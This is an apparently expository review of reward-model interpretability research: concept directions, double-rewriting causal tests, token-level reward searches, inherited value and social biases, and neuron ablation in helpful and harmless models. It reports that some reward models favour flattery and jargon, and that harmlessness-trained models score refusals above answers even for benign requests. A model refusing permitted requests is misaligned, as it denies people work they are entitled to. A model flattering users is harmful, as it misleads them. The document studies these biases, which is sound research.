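To find out what the population direction rewards, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with the directions of eleven named concepts. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses meant to differ only in that concept, such as a confident answer and a hesitant one. The researchers took the average difference between the paired responses' hidden states as the concept's direction. Seven concept directions had larger cosines with the population direction than expected by chance. Confidence had the largest, 0.077, but its direction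 accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

The eleven concepts are not eleven separate measurements, because many of their directions nearly coincide. The researchers measured the overlap with the effective rank. If $s_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

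Two directions of equal length at right angles have an effective rank of 2, and two identical ones have an effective rank of 1. The directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so their effective rank is about 1.4. A response that moves along the "safety" direction therefore moves almost as far along the "values" direction, and a researcher could report the same finding under either name. The effective rank was 3.48 for all eleven concepts and 1.54 for five concepts related to quality. For the synthetic control, the researchers replaced most of the overlapping concepts with stylistic ones, which raised the effective rank to 5.19 for twelve concepts.

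The directions also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts and compared the results:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Mean | 0.67 |

Two halves of one model's examples for a concept gave directions with cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the disagreement between the two models' directions. Repetition accounts for most of the shortfall in the mean cosine, which would be 0.85 without it. Both models had written suitable examples of repetition, but the resulting directions had opposite signs. The examples may have differed in something besides repetition, such as length or tone, that affected the hidden states more.

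Eldagla and colleagues point out that the cosines with the population direction, at 0.03 to 0.08, are far smaller than the disagreement between the two models. That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a concept's direction can change a lot without changing its angle to a third direction. When they repeated the analysis with the second model's examples, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. They recommend that researchers name the model that wrote the examples, or average each concept's direction over several models.

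## Tests that change the text being scored

Researchers can also find out what a reward model rewards by editing a response and comparing the scores of the two versions. This works for any model that returns a score, even if its hidden states are unavailable, and it measures the edit's effect on the reward instead of inferring it from a direction in those states. However, it's hard to change one attribute of a text without changing others.

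### Rewriting a response twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favours long responses. Comparing the average scores of the long and short responses in a dataset isn't enough, because length may be entangled with helpfulness. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate something more useful, the average change in reward if an attribute went from absent to present while the rest of the response stayed the same:

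$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the response with and without the attribute. The dataset contains only one of the two, so GPT-4o writes the other. For example, it is instructed to make the response longer and change nothing else.

When asked to change one attribute of a response, GPT-4o also corrects spelling, removes stray formatting codes and makes the tone slightly more formal. In the paper's example, a response with typos has a reward of −7.6. The rewrite also removes the typos, and the reward rises to −5.6, so the attribute appears to add 2.0. Reber and colleagues then have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original level of the attribute. This second rewrite is also free of typos and scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which differ in the attribute but not in the typos, gives an estimated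 effect of zero, so the whole 2.0 came from correcting the spelling.

The same thing happens with length. One forum answer in their data, on the history of shooting games, is written in lower case and repeats a word. ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a second rewrite that shortened the first 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.007 when the two rewrites are compared.

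The paper's appendix lists eight such answers, chosen at random. When one of the two texts is the original, the longer text scores higher for all eight answers, by an average of 0.019. When both are rewrites, the longer one scores higher for only five, and the average advantage falls to 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the two methods also gave very different results on the full dataset.

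Reber and colleagues tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They used DistilBERT as the reward model, a small classifier that judges whether a film review is positive and is accurate enough that length should hardly affect its scores. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation increased, the simple comparison of averages showed a growing effect of length, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

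They applied it to three released models with 8 billion parameters each. For FsfairX, ArmoRM's backbone, the simple comparison overstated the length bias. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a version of FsfairX trained to remove several biases, no longer favoured length but penalised complexity. ArmoRM also had a smaller length bias than FsfairX, and it did not penalise complexity.

### What double rewriting doesn't cancel

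Comparing two rewrites removes only the side effects that both share. If an unwanted change reverses along with the target attribute, it stays in the estimate. In one test of sentiment, GPT-4o rewrote a positive list of what a criminal justice degree can do as a list of what it cannot do, then rewrote that list to be positive again. ArmoRM scored the original 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. The estimated effect of sentiment is the difference between the two rewrites, 0.070, but the negative version also misinforms the reader, so that difference may mostly be a penalty for inaccuracy.

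The method also depends on an assumption about additivity. Let $W$ be the target attribute, $Z$ the properties that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic) and $\xi$ the properties that it may change (such as punctuation). Reber and colleagues assume that

$$R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi)$$

The method assumes that the target attribute doesn't interact with anything else GPT-4o changes during rewriting, though it may interact with the topic. Suppose length adds 1 point to the score in clean prose and nothing in prose full of typos. Both rewrites are clean, so the method will estimate the effect of length as 1 point even for a dataset in which every answer is full of typos. If the assumption fails, the estimates describe effects in text written in GPT-4o's style.

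Reber and colleagues also calculate the effect separately for responses that originally had the attribute and for those that didn't. If lengthening short answers adds 0.5 to the reward and shortening long answers takes away only 0.1, the effect of length depends on something that differs between the two groups. That could be the topic, another attribute or the original length. Such a gap is a reason to look for an interaction, but it doesn't identify a specific one.

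### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting on four reward models trained on Skywork's v0.2 pairs. Two were built on Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) and two on Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). The researchers used 100 questions for each of five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided which was better.

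Skew is how often a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. On average, models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. On these pairs, having more of an attribute had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

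Both measures need to be compared with chance. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, but they were poor at predicting when people would accept it. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Because people chose the flattering version about half the time, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on about half the pairs, however often it chose flattery. General language models acting as judges favoured flattery far more often than people did, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

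List formatting had the lowest disagreement, at 12.6%, but the list version won 89.5% of the time. If people favoured lists equally often, a model that chose them at random at that rate would disagree on only $2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19\%$ of pairs. The reward models disagree less often than that, but most of the agreement comes from a shared preference for lists.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these preferences as the choices of human annotators, but ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in this collection. The small advantage for jargon may therefore come from ArmoRM rather than from people. The trained models then exaggerated it.

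The two studies' findings on length are compatible. Reber and colleagues found that much of the apparent length bias disappeared once they corrected for other differences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the longer version won 60.1% of the time, a much smaller advantage than lists had.

Their published example of a length edit shows why even this figure is uncertain. The original is one sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day, replaces everyday words with technical ones and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The edit therefore increases specificity and jargon as well as length, and any of these changes could affect the reward model's score.

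### Changing two attributes at once

Reber et al. and Bharadwaj et al. change one attribute at a time, so each effect they measure is an average over the responses' other attributes. For instance, we learn that the OffsetBias model penalises complexity, but not whether the penalty is the same in short and long answers.

For an interaction between length and jargon, the four versions needed are plain, long, technical, and both long and technical. It would be tempting to use the original as the plain version and have GPT-4o write the other three, but this can create an interaction that doesn't exist. Suppose that neither attribute affects the reward and that the original has typos that cost it 2 points. All three rewrites are clean and score 2 points higher than the original. If the original scores 0, the contrast is

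$$2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$$

The attributes seem to interact strongly, but only spelling has affected the model's scores. Rewriting the plain version as well raises its score to 2 and makes the interaction contrast zero. A factorial test therefore also needs this step, as a test of one attribute does, and skipping it does at least as much harm.

RM-Bench is already close to this design because it has correct and incorrect responses in three styles. A researcher could use it to test for an interaction between correctness and style without writing any new text. They would subtract the incorrect response's score from the correct one's within each style, rather than computing accuracies, and check whether the gap shrinks as the formatting gets richer.

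### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Rewriting tests a few planned changes to ordinary responses. Another approach is to limit the response to a single token, so that a computer can score every possible one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes such a search on ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Skywork's, ArmoRM, URM and three GRM models. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. All the answers share one prompt, so the unknown constant $c(x)$ can't affect their order.

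Two GRM models from the same developer ranked words differently. The one built on Gemma 2 scored "love" highest, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The bottom of the Gemma model's ranking was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama model's was mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also placed some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

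They also repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Positive words scored higher for "best" and negative words for "worst", which shows that a word's score depends on the question. But the two rankings aren't exact opposites, because many tokens scored poorly for both questions and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both.

Common words also tended to score higher, and for "worst" this remained true in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for sentiment. The researchers suspect that this tendency is left over from the base model, because training a model to predict text favours common words and preference training gives no obvious reason to favour them.

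Position on RewardBench, like size, base model and developer, predicted which models rank words alike. In an analysis that combined all four properties, RewardBench position had the largest coefficient, 0.69. Of the other three, only base model added anything, with a coefficient of 0.05. But the properties overlap heavily among the ten models, so the analysis can't separate their effects well. For example, the three 27-billion-parameter models are all built on Gemma 2 and all rank in the top five.

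### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests the role of the base model more directly. The researchers scored the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They used lists of words that psychologists had already sorted by value. One list separates agency, which concerns individual goals and includes words such as "success", from communion, which concerns relationships and includes "family". Another covers five moral concerns. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each kind of word higher:

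| Value | Asked for something good | Asked for something bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

In the first three rows, the model that ranks the words higher as the greatest thing ranks them lower as the worst thing, as we'd expect if the models differ in what they value. The next three rows show no such reversal. A model that ranks words about loyalty higher both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing may just favour those words. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore strongest for agency, communion and care.

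On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

To see whether these preferences existed before reward training, the researchers compared the language models themselves. Let $p$ be the probability that Gemma gives to a word as the answer, and $q$ the probability that Llama gives to it. Under the usual RLHF objective, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to $\log(q/p)$, plus a constant for the prompt. Used on its own, this ratio favours junk. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore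 weight the ratio by the average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000003, while a word that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48. By this measure, the relative preference for "Freedom" over "Love" noted earlier for Llama 3.2 3B appeared in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. It generally grew with model size. Separate comparisons of word probabilities showed the same difference between agency and communion in the models before any chat training.

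The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Meanwhile, scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama model.

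The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data and was small after about 100,000 pairs from a larger collection. But models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The released GRM models also showed a large gap despite training on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their regularisation is designed to preserve the language model's abilities.

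These experiments show that reward models trained on the same preference data can still have different preferences. The size of the remaining gap is less certain. The researchers trained with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so their models may have kept more of the base model than Skywork's fully trained ones do. The test also probably makes the gap look larger than it would in ordinary use, because few preference pairs contain one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, and the base model has more influence where the pairs give little guidance. It may have much less influence on a comparison between a correct and an incorrect proof.

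A decomposition of a single reward model partly describes its base model. For example, a direction in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B that rewards answers encouraging independence could reflect what people prefer, but it could just as well come from Llama. Training a second reward model from Gemma or Qwen on the same preference pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If the direction appears in both models, the pairs are a more likely source, although two base models can also share a bias because they learned from similar web text.

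### Social bias and benchmark scores

A reward model's position on a leaderboard says little about some of these inherited preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports tests on 27 models, with a closer look at Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, ArmoRM, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B. One test uses StereoSet, a dataset in which a short context can continue with a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or an unrelated sentence. The study reports log-odds, which convert to these percentages for the Skywork model:

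| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure of 49% looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel. The other four models also favoured gender stereotypes. All five leaned towards the anti-stereotype for religion, but there were so few pairs that only one of those results was statistically clear. Using a single "stereotype" attribute to decompose any of these models' preferences would be misleading.

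Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model less sensitive to context. When choosing between a stereotype that fitted the context and an irrelevant sentence, four other models chose the stereotype in 87% to 95% of pairs, but InternLM2-7B-Reward, which had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypes, chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. When explicitly instructed to continue the text, it chose the fitting sentence about 87% of the time, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes became a mild preference for stereotypes.

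The wording of the prompt mattered even more in a test of common-sense morality. INF-ORM-70B picked the acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs when the prompt was a question about whether an action was acceptable and the response described the action. It picked correctly in 99.6% when the prompt was a request for a description of an acceptable action. In the first format, the response doesn't answer the prompt, so the low score is weak evidence about the model's moral judgment.

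A second dataset, WinoGender, provides much cleaner edits than a language model's rewrites because the two sentences in each pair, both about a worker, differ only in the pronoun. The Skywork model scored the female version higher in only 27% of pairs, compared with 47% for INF-ORM, 51% for ArmoRM, 60% for InternLM2 and 65% for Eurus. ArmoRM therefore looks unbiased on this test, but it had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, choosing them in about two thirds of pairs. Both results can be right because WinoGender averages over occupations, while StereoSet tests particular stereotypes.

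Reward models with related base models and training data can still differ in their gender preferences. Skywork and INF-ORM both start from Llama 3.1 Instruct models, and INF-ORM's training pairs derive from Skywork's, but their WinoGender results differ by 20 percentage points. INF-ORM is much larger, and its developers gave more weight to pairs with a clearer winner. Either difference could explain the gap.

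The study then compared bias with RewardBench scores, which were available for 24 of the 27 models. Eleven of these are chat models trained with direct preference optimisation, whose word probabilities can serve as rewards. The table gives rank correlations with the RewardBench score:

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical choices | 0.80 | 0.48 |
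| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but neither correlation for gender was statistically significant. The size of a model's preference for male or female pronouns on WinoGender also had almost no correlation with its RewardBench score (−0.09).

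Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more, but both correlations fell to about zero when the researchers compared only models from the same base-model family. Families with higher scores also happened to avoid these stereotypes more, so the base model predicted this behaviour better than the benchmark score did. The results therefore don't show that improving a reward model on RewardBench makes it less biased.

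## Tests that change the training data or the activations

The researchers who compared Llama with Gemma used the same preference pairs for both base models. Anyone with access to the weights can also train one base model on different sets of pairs to see whether learning one objective damages another. Another kind of experiment replaces some of a trained model's internal activations while it scores a response. Changing the pairs and replacing activations both avoid the side effects of rewriting text, but replacing activations has other side effects.

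### Training on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

HH-RLHF keeps its helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs apart. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used this separation to train three versions of each of six small base models: a helpful specialist on the helpfulness pairs, a harmless specialist on the harmlessness pairs, and a mixed model on both. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

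The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each kind of model ordered correctly. Each specialist was tested only on its own kind of pair. The last column is the specialists' average minus the mixed model's score.

| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
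| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |

The mixed models did worse in every row, although their training data included all the data used to train both specialists. The gap almost disappeared as SmolLM2 model size increased. There was no such trend in GPT-2, but the mixed GPT-2 large models varied the most between seeds.

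This loss is interference, because it appears only when we compare models with different training. We can't use it to determine whether helpfulness and harmlessness interact, because that would require four kinds of response to the same prompt, and none of the tests has them.

The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs also follow different rules. The better answer usually does what the user asked in the helpfulness pairs, but often declines in the harmlessness pairs. A mixed model can satisfy both rules by detecting harmful requests and scoring answers to them differently, which is context dependence. A specialist model doesn't need to learn this distinction. Some of the gap between mixed and specialist models may therefore come from the mixed models applying the wrong rule, rather than from having too few parameters. Retraining the mixed models with a tag on each prompt that names its source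 set would help separate the two explanations.

### Specialists that are wrong on purpose-built tests

Tanwar and Atanasova then tried all the models on 25 groups of test items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. These are average accuracies on five of the groups, all with two responses per prompt, so that guessing gives 50%:

| Test | Better response | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Retention |
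|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | The stronger model's answer | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | The answer to the actual question | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.24 |
| Refusals Dangerous | A refusal | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| XSTest, should refuse | A refusal | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should respond | An answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.68 |

A model with 0.2% accuracy chooses as consistently as one with 99.8% accuracy. The helpful specialist scores an answer above a refusal for almost any request, while the harmless specialist nearly always scores the refusal higher, even for harmless requests that sound alarming.

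In the four adversarial versions of LLMBar, the wrong answers look helpful. The helpful specialists scored between 21% and 41% on these versions and the harmless specialists between 64% and 74%, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model more robust. But a model that gives helpful-looking answers low scores will also get these pairs right, even if its scores don't depend on whether an answer follows the instruction. The harmless specialists' results on AlpacaEval Easy suggest that this is what happened, because they scored answers from GPT-4 Turbo above those from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, only 17.8% of the time.

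### Behavioural retention

To measure how much of the specialists' ability survives mixed training, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

If at least one specialist is right on 80 of 100 items, and the mixed model is right on 60 of those 80, retention is 0.75. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, and Tanwar and Atanasova describe these averages as low.

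But these figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a mixed model's successes were unrelated to the specialists', its retention would equal its accuracy. The mixed models' average accuracies were about 50% and 61%, close to their retention figures, and the table shows that the two measures are also close on each test. This is largely because the specialists have opposite tendencies. On Refusals Dangerous, the harmless specialist alone gets 95.8% of the items right, so the denominator of retention covers nearly the whole test, and retention can hardly differ from accuracy. Low retention therefore mostly shows that the mixed model did badly on that test. The comparison of held-out accuracies is better evidence of interference.

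### Switching neurons off

Tanwar and Atanasova examined the neurons in each layer's feed-forward component to find out where the two objectives are represented. Each neuron's activation controls how strongly the component adds a particular vector to the hidden state. They averaged each neuron's activation over the relevant HH-RLHF text and selected the 10% with the highest averages. They then ablated these neurons by setting their activations to zero while the model scored responses.

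Tanwar and Atanasova report that this lowered the harmless specialists' accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and the helpful specialists' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7. Accuracy on the opposing tests rose by about 1 point for the harmless specialists and about 5 for the helpful ones. They conclude that the neurons support their own objective and suppress the other.

The rises may have a simpler cause. When a model is consistently wrong on a test, damaging it moves its accuracy up towards 50%. Suppose that ablation turns 55% of a harmless specialist's judgments into coin tosses and leaves the rest unchanged. An accuracy of $p$ percent then becomes

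$$p' = 0.45\,p + 0.55 \times 50$$

The 55% is chosen to fit the results, but one value fits tests that moved in opposite directions:

| Harmless specialist's accuracy | Before ablation | After | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 95.8 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 74.3 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 17.8 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 15.9 | 34.3 | 34.6 |
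| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 32.8 | 30.1 |

So the average gains on opposing tests don't necessarily mean that the neurons suppress anything. After ablation, the scores also clustered more closely around zero, as we'd expect if the model had lost signal.

These averages cover models that behaved very differently. In GPT-2 large, ablation barely affected the harmless specialist. In GPT-2 medium, it reversed that specialist's preferences, with accuracy falling from 99.6% to 39.4% on prompts it should refuse and rising from 6.0% to 70.9% on those it should answer. Random choices would bring accuracy only to about 50%, so in this model, at least, removing the neurons did more than add noise.

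The value used to replace an activation also affects the results. If a neuron is always strongly active, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried substituting each neuron's average activation, which removes the variation between responses but keeps the usual level. Five of the six harmless specialists then lost no more than about 5 points of accuracy, and some improved, but most of the helpful specialists fell below 50%. Because these results varied so much, the researchers used zeros for everything else, though getting more stable results with zeros doesn't show that zero is the right replacement.

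The selection rule probably contributes to this problem because it selects neurons that are highly active rather than neurons that distinguish better responses from worse ones. The researchers found that activations on chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical on average. Some of the selected neurons may be active on almost any text.

### Neurons that both objectives use

The neurons selected in the helpful and harmless specialists overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. This baseline is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the later layers. The excess over 30% may not come from preference training, because both specialists started from the same base model, and a neuron that was already active on most text would tend to appear in both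 sets. Selecting neurons by the same rule in the untrained base model would show how much of the overlap existed before preference training.

Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons selected for only one objective never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points. This comparison depends on how many neurons each group contains, and the published figures are not quite consistent. If two sets each contain 10% of all neurons and overlap by 50% under the stated definition, the shared group contains 6.7% of all neurons and each unshared group contains 3.3%, but the paper reports a shared group of under 5%. The shared neurons also had to pass the activity threshold twice, so they are probably more active on average, and removing them would do more damage whatever they represent.

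Activation patching provides a better test of whether the objectives compete. For the same input, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful specialist into the mixed model, then did the same from the harmless specialist. They recorded +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect:

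| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random control for the shared neurons | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Selected for one objective only | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Random control for the one-objective neurons | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On the eight harmlessness tests, the same shared neurons pushed the mixed model in different directions depending on which specialist supplied the activations. Random neurons did not do this, so the shared neurons evidently carry information specific to each objective. The 17 helpfulness tests showed no clear effect in either direction. The measure also gives a change of 0.1 points the same weight as a change of 20 points.

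Opposite effects don't prove that sharing neurons caused the mixed models' losses. The specialists make opposite choices on most of these harmlessness tests, so activations that carry their preferences should have opposite effects even if sharing neurons did no harm. Researchers could test the cause by training a mixed model that has to use separate neurons for the two objectives and checking whether it matches the specialists' performance.

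### Whether stronger models have the same conflict

The reward models in this study are weak. On the four-way factuality questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the mixed models averaged 27%. No published study appears to have repeated the neuron experiments on stronger models. Doing so could show whether the loss of accuracy persists.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's original work with the same dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper describes reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on 42,000 pairs in proportions ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below 50% on the other kind at every size, so the below-chance results aren't limited to small models. Larger models, however, were less sensitive to the proportions.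 When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in the largest. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which fits the context-dependence explanation.

The same paper reports a control in which large models trained on both HH-RLHF and a set of human comparisons of summaries did as well on each as models trained on that dataset alone. Combining datasets therefore doesn't always cause interference, which seems to be worse when the datasets reward opposite behaviour.

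Better data can reduce the problem even in a small model. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed SmolLM2-1.7B models scored 46.7 on safety, 46.1 on mathematics and 37.5 on factuality in RewardBench 2. Skywork's smallest V2 model scored between 21 and 38 points higher on each, with about a third as many parameters. The base models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a small reward model can be good at both safety and other tasks.

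Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because one model might struggle to do well on both. *RMB* (2024) reports that among its ten best reward models, those ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. However, selecting the top ten can create this pattern even if the two abilities are unrelated across all models. For example, if a model needs a combined score of 160 to qualify, one that scores 95 on helpfulness needs only 65 on harmlessness, while one that scores 70 on helpfulness needs 90.

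Some evidence from chat models, however, suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere little with each other. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each objective as a vector that can be added to a model in adjustable amounts. The cosine similarities between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors were moderately positive, and the trade-off between the objectives was small. This doesn't rule out interference in reward models, because a chat model can serve both objectives by declining politely and suggesting something safe, whereas a reward model has to rank whichever two responses it receives.

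### Splitting a reward across layers

Activations can also be studied in existing reward models without retraining them. In April 2026, Nadaf released reward-lens and used it to compare Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 with ArmoRM on about 695 RewardBench pairs each. The pairs were grouped as helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, but the two responses in a safety pair, for example, can also differ in other ways, so the groups don't isolate single attributes.

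The 65 contributions mentioned earlier come from a short derivation. With $x_0$ for the last token's embedding, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the attention and feed-forward vectors of layer $\ell$, the state before the final rescaling is

$$x = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The model divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size $\rho$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. We can fold those constants into the reward head's direction and call the result $\hat{w}$. Then

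$$r = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot x_0}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} \left( \frac{\hat{w} \cdot a_\ell}{\rho} + \frac{\hat{w} \cdot m_\ell}{\rho} \right) + b$$

Each term except $b$ is one contribution. But Nadaf's library leaves the final rescaling out of the split and uses the head's own weights. This can matter when comparing two responses, because each has its own $\rho$. Suppose the preferred response has $\hat{w} \cdot x = 30$ and $\rho = 3$, and the other has 24 and 2. The preferred response leads by 6 before dividing by $\rho$, but trails by 2 afterwards, when the rewards are 10 and 12 (ignoring $b$). Nadaf says that the findings about depth, at least, hardly change if the rescaling is applied at every layer.

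### When a preference appears, and in which components

Adding up the contributions only as far as a given layer shows how the preferred response's lead develops. Nadaf recorded the depth at which the lead first reached half its final value, as a fraction of the whole network:

| Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
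| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork this happens around layer 29 of 32 for every category. In ArmoRM it happens earlier and varies much more between pairs. Even when the lead appears late, an earlier layer may already encode which response is better, but in a direction that $w$ doesn't pick up, because training fitted $w$ to the final state. Zhang and colleagues' SARM, which computes its score from sparse features halfway through a Llama model, is about as accurate as Skywork's full-length model.

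In Skywork, the components with the largest contributions were similar across categories. The top-ten lists for any two categories had an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00, again measured as the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either. For ArmoRM, the overlaps were 0.43 to 0.67. Nadaf describes Skywork's components as uniform across categories and ArmoRM's as specific to each, but the difference looks smaller in counts. Any two of Skywork's lists share nine or ten components, and any two of ArmoRM's share six to eight, while two random lists would share one or two. By this measure, ArmoRM also relies mostly on shared components.

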